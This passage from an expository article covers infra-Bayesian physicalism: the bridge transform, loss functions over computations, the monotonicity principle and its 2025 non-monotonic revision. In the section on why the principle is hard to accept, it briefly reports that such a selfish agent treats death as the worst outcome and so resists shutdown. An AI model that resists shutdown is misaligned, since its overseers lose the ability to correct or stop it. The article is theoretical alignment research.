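The upper probability that the program *does* run is 1 in all these cases, so in the first example the probability that it runs is anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The same asymmetry appears in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The upper probability that the universe runs the agent on a given history is always 1, so the paper studies the upper probability that the universe does not run the agent on that history.

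An agent can apply this test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the physical world in which it would lift its left hand after seeing a red room with the one in which it would lift its right. If the two worlds differ under the hypothesis, the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input, which is what it means for the agent to see a red room.

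The universe may run the same agent with a red room as input and also with a green one, and in this sense there can be two copies of it. But the manifest facts don't include how many times the universe runs the agent on the same input. Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies run on one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against random errors, or on one with thicker wires.

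### Properties of the transform

Kosoy and Appel prove the following for all finite $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$.

Discarding $\alpha$ after applying the transform gives back the original hypothesis, so $\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)=\Theta$. The transform therefore adds beliefs about what runs without changing any belief about physics or program outputs. Half of the proof takes $s$ to be the function that changes nothing. The other half starts from any member of $\Theta$ and sets $\alpha=\{y\}$, so that every program runs. If $s$ moves any weight to a different computational universe, the second step deletes that weight, so the condition holds.

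This construction also explains why the agent can never rule out that a program runs. More generally, $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ is *downward closed*. If we move some of a member's weight to smaller sets $\alpha$ that still contain $y$, we get another member, because a smaller $\alpha$ only causes more deletions. The monotonicity principle comes from this property, which the conservative bridge transform drops.

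Kosoy and Appel accept this one-sidedness because they want the transform to respect *refinement*. If $\Theta_1\subseteq\Theta_2$, then $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1)\subseteq\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2)$, so a more informative hypothesis never adds possibilities. Similarly, describing physics in more detail never adds possibilities for which programs run. Suppose we first describe a computer only by whether it is plugged in, which doesn't depend on what its programs output. Given only this description, it is possible that no program runs. If we add the contents of the computer's memory, we may find that a program certainly runs. The rough description must therefore also allow for that program running.

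Formally, let $t:\Phi_2\to\Phi_1$ map each detailed state to its rough version. Then for every hypothesis $\Theta$ on $\Gamma\times\Phi_2$,

$$(\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\subseteq\mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\Theta\big).$$

Extra detail doesn't change the agent's beliefs about which programs run if that detail depends on the programs only through the rough state, as random noise in a photograph of the lamp would.

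Mixing hypotheses can destroy information. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp is green when the program outputs 1 and red when it outputs 0, and that under another the colors are the other way round. Under either hypothesis, the program certainly runs. Now mix them with equal weights. Whether the output is 0 or 1, the mixture allows red and green with probability 1/2 each, so the color no longer has to depend on the output. The upper probability that the program doesn't run goes from 0 to 1. In general, for any $p$ between 0 and 1,

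$$p\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2)\subseteq\mathrm{Br}\big(p\,\Theta_1+(1-p)\,\Theta_2\big).$$

The two sides are equal if the hypotheses have no physical states in common, for example if the state includes how someone wired the lamp. This matters for an agent with a prior that gives probability $\zeta(i)$ to hypothesis $\Theta_i$, each with its own set $\Phi_i$. The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, forgets the physical states and then mixes the results:

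$$\sum_i\zeta(i)\,\mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i).$$

It would get the same answer by combining all the $\Phi_i$ into one large set without overlaps and applying the transform once.

The transform is also *idempotent*. If we apply it, discard the physical state, and apply it again with $\alpha$ in the physical state's place, we get the same manifest facts, apart from the smaller sets that downward closure always allows. So $\alpha$ already contains all the information about computations that we could get from the physical state. Kosoy has suggested that one might therefore reformulate the theory without $\Phi$, though $\Phi$ may still be needed to say which hypotheses are simple.

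The last property is about *conjunction*, which means adding a mathematical fact to a hypothesis. Let $F\subseteq\Gamma$ be the set of computational universes in which the fact holds. Restricting the hypothesis to $F$ and then applying the transform gives the same result as applying the transform first, then restricting to $y\in F$ and replacing each $\alpha$ with $\alpha\cap F$.

For example, suppose a lamp lights up when the outputs of programs A and B differ. If it stays dark, $\alpha$ can be {00, 11}, and neither program has to run. If the hypothesis also assumes that B outputs 0, then $F=\{00,10\}$ and $\alpha\cap F=\{00\}$. Now A must run, since a dark lamp means that its output is 0. B also counts as running, but only because the hypothesis assumes its output. The lamp is the same in both cases, so which programs run depends partly on the mathematical facts that a hypothesis assumes.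 It is therefore not obvious that two physicalist agents must agree.

We can therefore ignore any program whose output is a known function of the others. For example, if program C always outputs the opposite of A, we can leave C out of $\Gamma$, apply the transform, and then add C back.

Small changes to a hypothesis also have only small effects on its transform, although this can fail once the sets are infinite.

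### Why one probability distribution is not enough

A Bayesian agent would assign a single probability to each output. Suppose that in the first lamp example it considers both outputs equally likely. Its hypothesis then contains one distribution $\mu$ and everything smaller:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Output 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a member of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ has a total of 1, it must match $\mu$ exactly when we forget $\alpha$. Suppose it puts weight $\varepsilon$ on output 0, a red lamp and $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. If $s$ maps both 0 and 1 to 1, the pair of output 1 and a red lamp keeps its weight of 0.25 and gains at least $\varepsilon$. The hypothesis allows at most 0.25 for that pair, so $\varepsilon$ must be zero.

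The same argument works for any number of programs and any single distribution. In every member with no missing probability, $\alpha=\{y\}$ and every program runs, even if the lamp's color has nothing to do with the output. Members with missing probability can include the case where a program doesn't run. But if the program has $n$ equally likely outputs, they can give this case a probability of at most $1/n$, because we can choose an $s$ that moves all the weight on $\alpha=\Gamma$ to a single output, which has probability $1/n$.

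Kosoy summarizes the problem as more or less all programs always running under Bayesian hypotheses. The transform works only if the agent assigns no fixed probability to the output. The hypothesis then includes a full distribution for each possible output, so replacing one output with another isn't limited by a total probability that the outputs must share.

The same goes for the agent's own decisions. To consider what would happen if its program output 1, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to output 0. Suppose its hypothesis is a single distribution under which it outputs 0 with probability 0.99. Each remaining contribution then has total weight at most 0.01. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of output 1 is also at most 0.01, however bad its consequences, so the agent would tend to favor outputs it was almost certain not to produce. If the hypothesis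 instead leaves the agent's output open, each option keeps a full probability distribution, and the agent can compare their consequences.

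## How is a loss function over computations built?

The bridge transform gives a physicalist agent beliefs about pairs $(y,\alpha)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $\alpha$ represents the manifest facts. To make decisions, the agent also needs a loss function, which Kosoy and Appel define on the same pairs. The agent can therefore care only about what programs output and which of them the universe runs.

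### Why not physical states?

Each hypothesis has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, so a loss function on one hypothesis's states is undefined on another's. For example, an agent that wants paperclips may find that the best hypothesis describes quantum fields and doesn't include paperclips. This problem is usually called an ontological crisis.

Kosoy and Appel consider a simple repair, which is to fix a set $\Phi_0$ of states in which the agent's values make sense and require every hypothesis to come with a map $\nu:\Phi\to\Phi_0$. For quantum fields, $\nu$ would map each field configuration to the paperclips it contains. But $\nu$ is a kind of bridge rule, and it brings back two problems that physicalism was meant to solve. One is that a hypothesis can refer to anything $\nu$ picks out with little added complexity. Once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, adding that the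 strength of electromagnetism changes if all paperclips are red takes only a few more words, even though this would be extremely complicated as a law of physics.

The other problem is manipulation by hypothetical simulators. Suppose someone in another universe writes a simulated history of our paperclips directly into that universe's basic physical variables. The map $\nu$ for this hypothesis then has a very short description, so a prior that favors simplicity gives it too much weight.

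A loss on pairs $(y,\alpha)$ avoids this because $\Gamma$ is the same for every hypothesis. $\Gamma$ can also be the same for every agent, whatever its sensors and actuators. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* points out that this makes it trivial to define when two agents have the same loss function. Defining this is hard for Cartesian agents because each one's rewards depend on its own actions and observations.

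This makes some preferences impossible. Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that in some sense it could not. A quantum world may contain a simulation of a classical one, or the other way round, and the loss function does not depend on which of the two is the simulation. Kosoy said that one can find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the puzzle of what makes something real.

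### The selfish loss

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences. Its loss is built from an ordinary loss $L(d)$ for each destiny $d$, where a destiny is now a sequence of actions and observations of a fixed finite length, ending with an action. To turn this into a loss on pairs $(y,\alpha)$, we have to work out which histories the agent experiences.

Let $G$ be the agent's program. The agent experiences the history $h$ followed by the action $a$ if three conditions hold:

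- at every earlier point in $h$, all members of $\alpha$ agree that $G$ takes the action recorded there;
- all members of $\alpha$ agree that $G$ takes action $a$ after $h$;
- $h$ is consistent with $y$, so any results that the agent has seen on its computer are correct.

Let $X_{y\alpha}$ be the set of all these histories. The selfish loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{ha\in X_{y\alpha}}\ \max_{d\,:\,ha\sqsubseteq d}L(d),$$

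where $ha\sqsubseteq d$ means that the destiny $d$ begins with $ha$. Each experienced history gets the loss of its worst continuation, and the lowest of these is the agent's loss.

For example, suppose an agent first goes into a room or stays out, then sees a green or red light, and finally sits or stands. If it goes in, its loss is 0.1 for sitting in green light, 0.3 for standing in green light, 0.6 for sitting in red light and 0.9 for standing in red light. If it stays out, its loss is always 0.5. The agent's program goes in and then sits, whatever the color of the light.

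| What the universe runs | Experienced histories and their worst continuations | Selfish loss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, which sees green | in (0.9); in, green, sit (0.1) | 0.1 |
| One copy, which sees red | in (0.9); in, red, sit (0.6) | 0.6 |
| One copy, which dies after going in | in (0.9) | 0.9 |
| Two copies, one for each color | in (0.9); in, green, sit (0.1); in, red, sit (0.6) | 0.1 |

In the first row, $\alpha$ contains every computational universe in which the program goes in and then sits if the light is green. The program's action in red light varies across these universes, so the red-light history doesn't count.

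The copy that dies has a loss of 0.9, although its program would never have stood in red light. The worst continuation can include actions the program would not take, so dying early is never better than any life with the same beginning. But if one copy dies after going in and another goes on to see red, the loss is 0.6. Both copies have the same history up to the death, and the manifest facts don't include the number of copies, so the death doesn't change the loss.

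When two copies both live full lives, the loss is that of the better-off copy. An agent like this would prefer to be split, because the expected loss is 0.35 if a fair coin decides which color a single copy sees, but the loss is 0.1 if one copy sees each color.

Giving the agent false memories doesn't lower the loss. Suppose someone runs the program with a fabricated memory of going in and seeing green, but the universe never runs the program's first step. The members of $\alpha$ then differ on the first action, so the agent experiences nothing, and the formula has nothing to minimize over. The natural convention is to set the loss to the greatest loss of any destiny, which is 0.9 here.

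The rule about the better-off copy makes a difference in quantum mechanics, where copies of the agent can exist in several branches. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example in which the agent measures a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, and has a loss of 0 for one result and 1 for the other. By the standard rules both results are equally likely, so the expected loss is 1/2. For the selfish physicalist agent it is at most 1/3, because sometimes there is a copy for each result and only the lower loss counts. Over a long life, the lowest average losses under the two calculations converge if the agent can always get from any observation to any other, but the difference remains if the first result is irreversible.

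Taking the minimum over copies is one option. Kosoy has also mentioned adding up contributions from all the programs that run, but thought the minimum less extreme. Any choice must satisfy the 2021 theory's monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never increases the loss. The minimum satisfies it because a smaller $\alpha$ can only add experienced histories, but an average over copies violates it because adding the copy that sees red would raise the loss from 0.1 to 0.35. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* drops the requirement and so allows many more kinds of selfish loss.

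### Things the agent does not observe

Most people care about things they never see. Suppose an agent looks after a plant in a locked greenhouse and can see only a warning light. Kosoy and Appel describe this kind of case with a set of hidden states, which could include, for example, the plant's health and the dryness of its soil. A program $T(s,a,b)$ computes the next state from the current state $s$, the agent's action $a$ and an action $b$ by nature, such as the weather. A function $E(s)$ gives the observation, here whether the light is on. The loss $L$ can depend on the whole sequence, including the hidden states.

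A history now counts if the agent experiences its visible part, every observation equals $E$ of the corresponding state, and $T$ leads from each state to the next under every member of $\alpha$. The first state only has to match the first observation. The loss is again the loss of a history's worst continuation, minimized over the histories that count.

The program $T$ is part of what the agent means by a plant, not a hypothesis about what the world consists of. A real or simulated plant counts if its growth reveals the outputs of $T$. Kosoy and Appel also mention a version in which $T$ does not take the agent's action as an input. The agent's policy then matters only because the hypothesis links the outputs of $G$ to those of $T$, so different policies lead the universe to run different histories of the plant.

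### Gliders

In the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells updates in steps. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Suppose an agent's loss is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of gliders on the grid at time 4.

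Let $T_t$ be the program that computes a cell's state after $t$ steps from the square of $(2t+1)^2$ cells that can affect it. An admissible history is a finite patch $C$ of space and time, with a state $h$ for each cell in it. The patch must contain every earlier cell that can affect a cell in the patch. In addition, all members of $\alpha$ must agree that $T_t$ gives the right state for each cell when applied to its surroundings $t$ steps earlier. If $Z_\alpha$ is the set of admissible histories, the loss is

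$$L_{\mathrm{cell}}(\alpha)=\min_{(C,h)\in Z_\alpha}\ \max_{g\,:\,g|_C=h}L(g),$$

where $g$ assigns a state to every cell at every time and matches $h$ on the patch.

A patch that includes a 5-by-5 square at time 4, which is enough for a glider and a border of dead cells, must also include a 7-by-7 square at time 3, and so on back to a 13-by-13 square at time 0, for 445 cells in all. If someone runs this part of the Game of Life on a laptop, the patch is admissible. In the worst case there are no gliders outside it, so its loss is 1/2. If the universe runs none of these programs, the patch can contain only cells at time 0, which may have any state, and the loss is 1.

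As it stands, however, the definition doesn't distinguish one simulated glider from many, because the input of $T_t$ is the surroundings of a cell, without its position. Once the universe has computed one glider's patch, we can place a thousand copies of the patch far apart on the grid, and the result is still admissible. The loss is then at most 1/1001, and more copies bring it as close to zero as we like.

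The construction also depends on what the agent doesn't know. A cell and its eight neighbors have only 512 possible combinations of states, and a large enough simulation can go through all of them. Suppose one has done so, and the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that $T_2$ applies $T_1$ twice, $T_3$ applies it three times, and so on. All members of $\alpha$ then agree on every $T_t$, so every possible history of the Game of Life counts as run. The hypothesis can avoid this only by leaving the results of long computations open, even though the one-step rule determines them. An agent with limited computing power may do this naturally, because making a hypothesis consistent with the rule for all inputs is as hard as running the computations.

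### Diamonds and chance

Kosoy and Appel expect the same method to work for an agent that values diamond. Someone first has to choose a theory of physics that defines diamond. Classical physics could define it by its physical and chemical properties, and quantum mechanics by its molecular structure. The two definitions may apply to the same things in our universe but to different things in others, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of convention. A history with diamond then counts if the universe runs the computation that simulates that history in the chosen theory. If the theory is incomplete, nature's actions can fill the gaps. Human values might have a similar form, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains in place of physics.

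The method fails when the theory involves chance, and Kosoy and Appel leave this case open. The definitions need a program that returns a single next state, so that the members of $\alpha$ can agree on it. If the theory gives a carbon sample a 1% chance of turning into diamond, there is no single next state for the program to return.

We could give the program its random bits as an input. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the example of how a version of ChatGPT would answer a question if all its random bits were zero. But the loss then doesn't depend on the probabilities. If someone simulates the carbon sample with bits chosen to produce diamond, the universe runs a history with diamond, and the agent gets full credit. The program could instead return the probabilities. Running it would then establish that the chance of diamond is 1%, and the loss would be the same whether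 or not any diamond formed.

A solution would have to specify which histories of such a theory count as run, given $\alpha$, and how their probabilities affect the loss. When all probabilities are 0 or 1, it should give the same results as the existing definitions. If the physical universe itself follows the theory, we would also expect the loss to be close to the ordinary average loss. The hard part is preventing the agent from rigging simulations. A lucky run and a rigged one can carry out the same computation, so it is hard to distinguish them with a loss function that depends only on computations.

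The work on quantum mechanics doesn't solve this problem, because the randomness there is in the physical hypothesis, and the agent cares about its own experiences, which depend on a deterministic program.

Kosoy and Appel also suggest allowing for uncertainty about the loss function, which an AI would need if it had to learn what its user wants. This adds a variable $\lambda$ to the hypothesis, with one value for each possible loss function, and it isn't clear how the bridge transform should treat it. Suppose the user wants either diamond or gold, and the output of some program about the user's brain determines which. If $\lambda$ is part of the physical state, the program's output can be inferred from the state, so the program counts as running even if nothing else in the universe depends on it. If we leave $\lambda$ out when applying the transform, the program may not count as running.

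Neither problem appears to have a published solution, and *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* doesn't include either among its research directions. But Kosoy and Appel have a result about a similar choice, which is whether to put some of the programs in the computational universe, put them in the physical state, or leave them out. The agent's beliefs about which of the other programs run are most precise in the first case and least precise in the last. The treatment of $\lambda$ could therefore affect what the agent believes about the universe as well as what it wants.

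## Must a physicalist agent prefer more computation to less?

Under the 2021 version of the theory, a physicalist agent must behave as if running another program could never make things worse, whatever loss function we give it. Kosoy and Appel call this constraint the *monotonicity principle*. It comes from combining the bridge transform with worst-case reasoning, and the 2025 revision removes it by changing the transform.

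### Where the constraint comes from

Beliefs that come from the bridge transform are downward closed, meaning that if we move some of a member's weight to a smaller $\alpha$ that still contains the computational universe $y$, we get another member. A smaller $\alpha$ means that the universe runs more computation.

Now take any loss function $L(y,\alpha)$ and define

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\beta\,:\,y\in\beta\subseteq\alpha}L(y,\beta).$$

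This is the greatest loss that could result if the universe ran everything that $\alpha$ requires and possibly more. It can't decrease when $\alpha$ grows, because a larger set has more subsets. It is also the smallest function with this property that is nowhere below $L$. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves that replacing $L$ with $L_{\max}$ doesn't change the expected loss under any downward-closed belief.

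The worst case for $L_{\max}$ is at least as bad as the worst case for $L$, since $L_{\max}$ is never below $L$. To show the converse, we start with the member of the belief that gives $L_{\max}$ its greatest expectation. We move any weight it has on each $(y,\alpha)$ to $(y,\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the subset of $\alpha$ at which $L$ reaches its maximum. The result is still a member of the belief, and the expectation of $L$ under it equals the expectation of $L_{\max}$ under the original. The worst case for $L$ is therefore at least as bad as the worst case for $L_{\max}$.

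To compare policies, the agent can keep only the computational universes in which its program follows a given policy. This restricts $y$ and not $\alpha$, so the remaining beliefs are still downward closed and the result applies to each policy. (Kosoy and Appel prefer a rule that holds the agent responsible only for histories it experiences. That rule also depends on $\alpha$, so the argument doesn't carry over automatically.)

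### A red room and a green room

Kosoy explained the principle to a confused reader with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Program $R$ computes the agent's action when it sees a red room, and program $G$ does the same for a green room. If we ignore entanglement between the programs, the universe can run neither, only $R$, only $G$, or both. The monotonicity principle then imposes four inequalities:

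$$L(\alpha_\varnothing)\ge L(\alpha_R),\quad L(\alpha_\varnothing)\ge L(\alpha_G),\quad L(\alpha_R)\ge L(\alpha_{RG}),\quad L(\alpha_G)\ge L(\alpha_{RG}).$$

Running neither program must be the worst case and running both must be the best. The inequalities don't compare $R$ with $G$, so the agent can still strongly prefer green rooms to red ones.

Suppose we ignore the principle and write a loss function for an agent that hates red rooms:

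| What the universe runs | $L$ | $L_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Only $R$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only $G$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent acts on the last column. It is indifferent between an empty universe and one with a red room, although we told it that the red room was much worse. If there is already a green room, it is indifferent to adding a red one, and would add it for the slightest benefit. This is because the agent can't rule out that the universe already runs $R$ somewhere. In the worst case it does, so adding a red room doesn't make the worst case any worse.

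### Why this is hard to accept

If the loss depends only on which programs the universe runs, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome. Creating a separate world that never interacts with ours can't be bad on balance, even if everyone in it is miserable. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. The loss can also depend on the programs' outputs, in which case these comparisons hold only when the outputs stay the same, but Kosoy doesn't think this changes the conclusions much.

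People's preferences don't seem to work this way. Most of us can imagine a life worse than death or a world worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". About a year after the paper came out, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution then known required accepting something philosophically strange.

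Matolcsi argued in 2023 that the problem isn't specific to physicalism. He assumed that a thousand copies of the same suffering are less than a thousand times as bad as one. He then imagined offering an infra-Bayesian agent a deal in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years.

The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks. In the worst case, vast numbers of copies of exactly this torture already exist there. If the badness of $n$ copies grows like $\sqrt n$ and there are already a trillion, one more adds only about half a millionth of the badness of the first. The worst case for ice cream is that there are no copies, so the child's ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the deal. An ordinary Bayesian that believes a large universe contains many copies of everything would still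 refuse, because it has no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow for anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalist hypotheses did allow this, because it gave the bridge transform good properties when a description of the world became more detailed. Kosoy conjectured that these properties were important for learning, but didn't know whether they were necessary.

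Matolcsi's conclusion also fails if every copy counts in full. Counting copies this way would be hard to combine with physicalism, because the manifest facts don't include the number of copies.

### Four responses

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lists four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible.

Perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Humans could evolve without thinking of their own minds as an ordinary part of the universe, and took many centuries to start doing so. We may therefore need a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. To describe such an agent, a physicalist hypothesis might need an extra part that predicts, for example, which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

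Kosoy later developed this into a proposal for *transcartesian* agents, AI systems that treat their user as a Cartesian agent. Each hypothesis includes a map from physical states to the user's history of actions and observations. The actions in this history must match the outputs of the user's program. The AI's loss can depend on the user's history in any way, so it can be higher for a painful life than for an early death. The loss can also depend on $(y,\alpha)$, but the monotonicity principle still applies to that dependence. Suffering that the user never encounters would therefore remain a problem, unless the user's history also includes hidden states that the user cares about, an extension Kosoy mentions.

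The map is a bridge rule, and a more complicated map makes a hypothesis less likely. This AI could therefore believe it is in a simulation when a purely physicalist agent would not. Kosoy doesn't consider this an alignment failure, since the user would find the same hypothesis compelling.

Another possibility is that the formalism is flawed. Kosoy and Appel saw in 2021 that they could easily avoid the principle by keeping only the members of the bridge transform with the largest possible $\alpha$. They decided against this because more informative hypotheses would no longer give more informative results, which they expected would somehow damage the agent's ability to learn.

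The third response reinterprets the preference for death over suffering as a belief about death. An agent has never experienced its own death, so it has to be uncertain about what follows. Suppose death has a loss of 1 and a life of suffering has a loss of 0.95. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an apparent death leads to a life with a loss of 0.3, its expected loss from dying is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.3=0.93$, so it prefers to die. A prior that gives every possibility some weight will always give some to such an afterlife. Similar reasoning applies to the destruction of the world. But many people who would choose death over torture expect nothing afterwards, and this response can explain their choice only by attributing to them a hope they would deny having.

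Finally, we could accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy and Appel support this with a toy model in which an AI learns its user's loss function over histories of a cellular automaton and then minimizes the physicalist version of it. The AI may choose wrongly if it has to decide between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then something has already gone terribly wrong. It may also choose wrongly by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, since only the best one counts. It usually has no reason to create the bad ones, but it might if it compromises between several users by giving each a separate world, because Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

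Kosoy and Appel concluded that the principle might not cause serious misalignment in practice, but warned that they could easily have overlooked something. Kosoy has also argued that an AI of this kind wouldn't create much suffering, because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly objects to relying on such arguments. One reader was more sympathetic to accepting the principle, and suggested that we prefer non-existence to some kinds of suffering only as a side effect of the intense aversion to them that evolution gave us.

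### The 2025 revision

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops the second response. Ogren wrote the article and credits Kosoy with all of its mathematics. It begins by redefining what an agent may believe about computations, without mentioning physics. A *computationalist hypothesis* is an ultracontribution $\Xi$ on pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to pairs with $y\in\alpha$.
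2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, if we take a member of $\Xi$, move its weight from each $(y,\alpha)$ to $(s(y),\alpha)$ and delete what ends up outside $\alpha$, the result is also in $\Xi$.

For example, let $\Gamma=\{1,2,3\}$. The first condition excludes the pair $(3,\{1,2\})$. If $\Xi$ has a member with all its weight on $(1,\{1,2,3\})$, the second condition requires $\Xi$ to have another with all its weight on $(2,\{1,2,3\})$ and a third with all its weight on $(3,\{1,2,3\})$. A member with all its weight on $(1,\{1\})$ doesn't require any others. So the agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe depends on the answer.

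The beliefs from the 2021 bridge transform also satisfy these conditions, but they are downward closed as well, which the new definition doesn't require.

The second condition also restricts how programs can depend on each other. Suppose that the universe runs program $Q$ exactly when program $P$ outputs "yes". Then $P$ must run too, even if it outputs "no" and $Q$ never starts. If $P$ didn't run, some $\alpha$ would contain both a computational universe where $P$ outputs "yes" and one where it outputs "no". We could then change $P$'s output by moving weight from one to the other while leaving $\alpha$ the same. But $\alpha$ determines whether $Q$ runs, so $Q$ would no longer depend on $P$. (If $P$ has more than two possible outputs, it may run only partially.)

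Ogren also shows that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist, as is the convex hull of two such hypotheses. He considers this weak evidence that the concept is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

An agent still needs a way to get from physics to computations. The revision calls the 2021 transform *liberal* and adds a *conservative* one, written $\mathrm{CBr}(\Theta)$. We construct it from the liberal transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ in four steps:

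1. Keep only the maximal members of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$. These are the members to which we can't add any weight, and in which we can't move any weight to a larger $\alpha$, without leaving $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$.
2. For every $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, move the weight of these members with $s$, delete what falls outside $\alpha$, and add the results to the set.
3. Add all mixtures and limit points.
4. Add every contribution that is nowhere larger than one already in the set.

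The first step removes the monotonicity principle. The liberal transform allows any program to be running, whether or not anything in physics depends on it. The conservative transform makes $\alpha$ as large as the hypothesis permits, so a program counts as not running unless something requires it to run. The second step ensures that the result is a computationalist hypothesis once we discard the physical states. The last two steps turn the result into an ultracontribution. The final step only reduces weights and never moves any to a smaller $\alpha$, so it doesn't bring back the monotonicity principle.

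If nothing in the physical world depends on either program, the conservative transform gives $\alpha_\varnothing$, and the agent that hates red rooms has a loss of 0.5. If the physical state reveals the output of $R$ and nothing about $G$, the transform gives $\alpha_R$ and the loss is 0.9. The agent now prefers the empty universe, as we intended.

For programs that affect physics only some of the time, the result is less simple. In the earlier example, a lamp is red with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.5 if it outputs 1. Under the liberal transform, the probability that the program runs can be anything from 0.3 to 1. Every full probability distribution in the conservative transform puts it at exactly 0.3. But members with missing probability can give it more. One maximal member has these weights:

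| Output $y$ | Manifest facts $\alpha$ | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | red | 0.48 |
| 1 | {0, 1} | red | 0.20 |
| 1 | {0, 1} | green | 0.20 |

An agent whose loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 otherwise therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.48, not 0.3.

Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those under which some program certainly doesn't run. To do this, Ogren uses the manifest facts as the physical states, treats the $\alpha$ of a computationalist hypothesis $\Xi$ as a description of physics, and applies the transform to get a new set $\alpha'$. This set can't contain any $y'$ outside $\alpha$, because otherwise we could move weight to $y'$ and get a pair $(y',\alpha)$ that the first condition forbids. So $\alpha'$ is a subset of $\alpha$, and in the maximal members the two are equal. Discarding the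 physical states then gives back exactly $\Xi$. The liberal transform would also add all the smaller sets, so it can produce only hypotheses that obey the monotonicity principle.

Without the principle, an agent can care about *mindcrime*, which is harm to people who exist only inside a computation. Suppose an agent wants to know how a person would react to terrible news. Simulating that person's brain in full detail would create real distress, which the agent can now count as a loss. It can avoid this loss by using rough psychological knowledge to narrow down the possible reactions, since it can know something about a program's output without running the program.

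This may make the agent too cautious to learn, because learning requires experiments and any of them might cause harm. Ogren suggests that the agent may have to ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer.

### The price

The conservative transform does not respect refinement, meaning that after the transform, a more informative hypothesis can allow possibilities that the less informative one excludes. The counterexample in *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* has two computational universes, $\Gamma=\{1,2\}$, which we can think of as the two possible outputs of one program. It has only one physical state, so nothing physical can depend on the output.

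Compare a hypothesis that assumes nothing with one that assumes the output is 1. The possible pairs $(y,\alpha)$ are:

| Hypothesis | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | $(1,\{1\})$, $(2,\{2\})$, $(1,\{1,2\})$, $(2,\{1,2\})$ | $(1,\{1,2\})$, $(2,\{1,2\})$ |
| Output is 1 | $(1,\{1\})$ | $(1,\{1\})$ |

In the liberal column, the extra assumption only eliminates possibilities. In the conservative column, an agent that knows nothing is certain the program doesn't run, while an agent that knows the output is certain it does. If the loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, the extra information raises the expected loss from 0 to 1. Under the liberal transform, the expected loss is 1 in both cases, and making a hypothesis more informative can never increase it.

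Describing physics in more detail causes the same problem. Suppose a lamp is always red if a program outputs 0 and always green if it outputs 1. A description that includes the color implies that the program runs. If the description omits the color, the conservative transform implies that the program certainly doesn't run, whereas the liberal one leaves both possibilities open. An agent that starts with a rough theory of the world may therefore be wrongly confident that some programs don't run.

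### Can an agent learn that a program is not running?

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still contains some truth about learning. On this view, which Kosoy has not proved, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. This would limit the guarantees we can expect for a physicalist agent.

The claim resembles the point that seeing one black swan proves black swans exist, while seeing only white ones doesn't rule them out. If a screen shows a program's outputs for a long list of inputs, the agent can check a few of them and become confident that something is running the program on the rest. But the program could still be running elsewhere even if the agent sees no such screen.

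To see how this could limit an agent, suppose it can press a button that gives it a small benefit but also runs a program $P$, which simulates someone in pain. The loss is 0.5 if $P$ runs anywhere, plus 0.1 if the agent goes without the benefit. Under one hypothesis, $P$ is already running somewhere the agent will never see. Under the other, $P$ runs only if the agent presses the button.

| | Press | Don't press |
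|---|---|---|
| $P$ already runs elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $P$ runs nowhere else | 0.5 | 0.1 |

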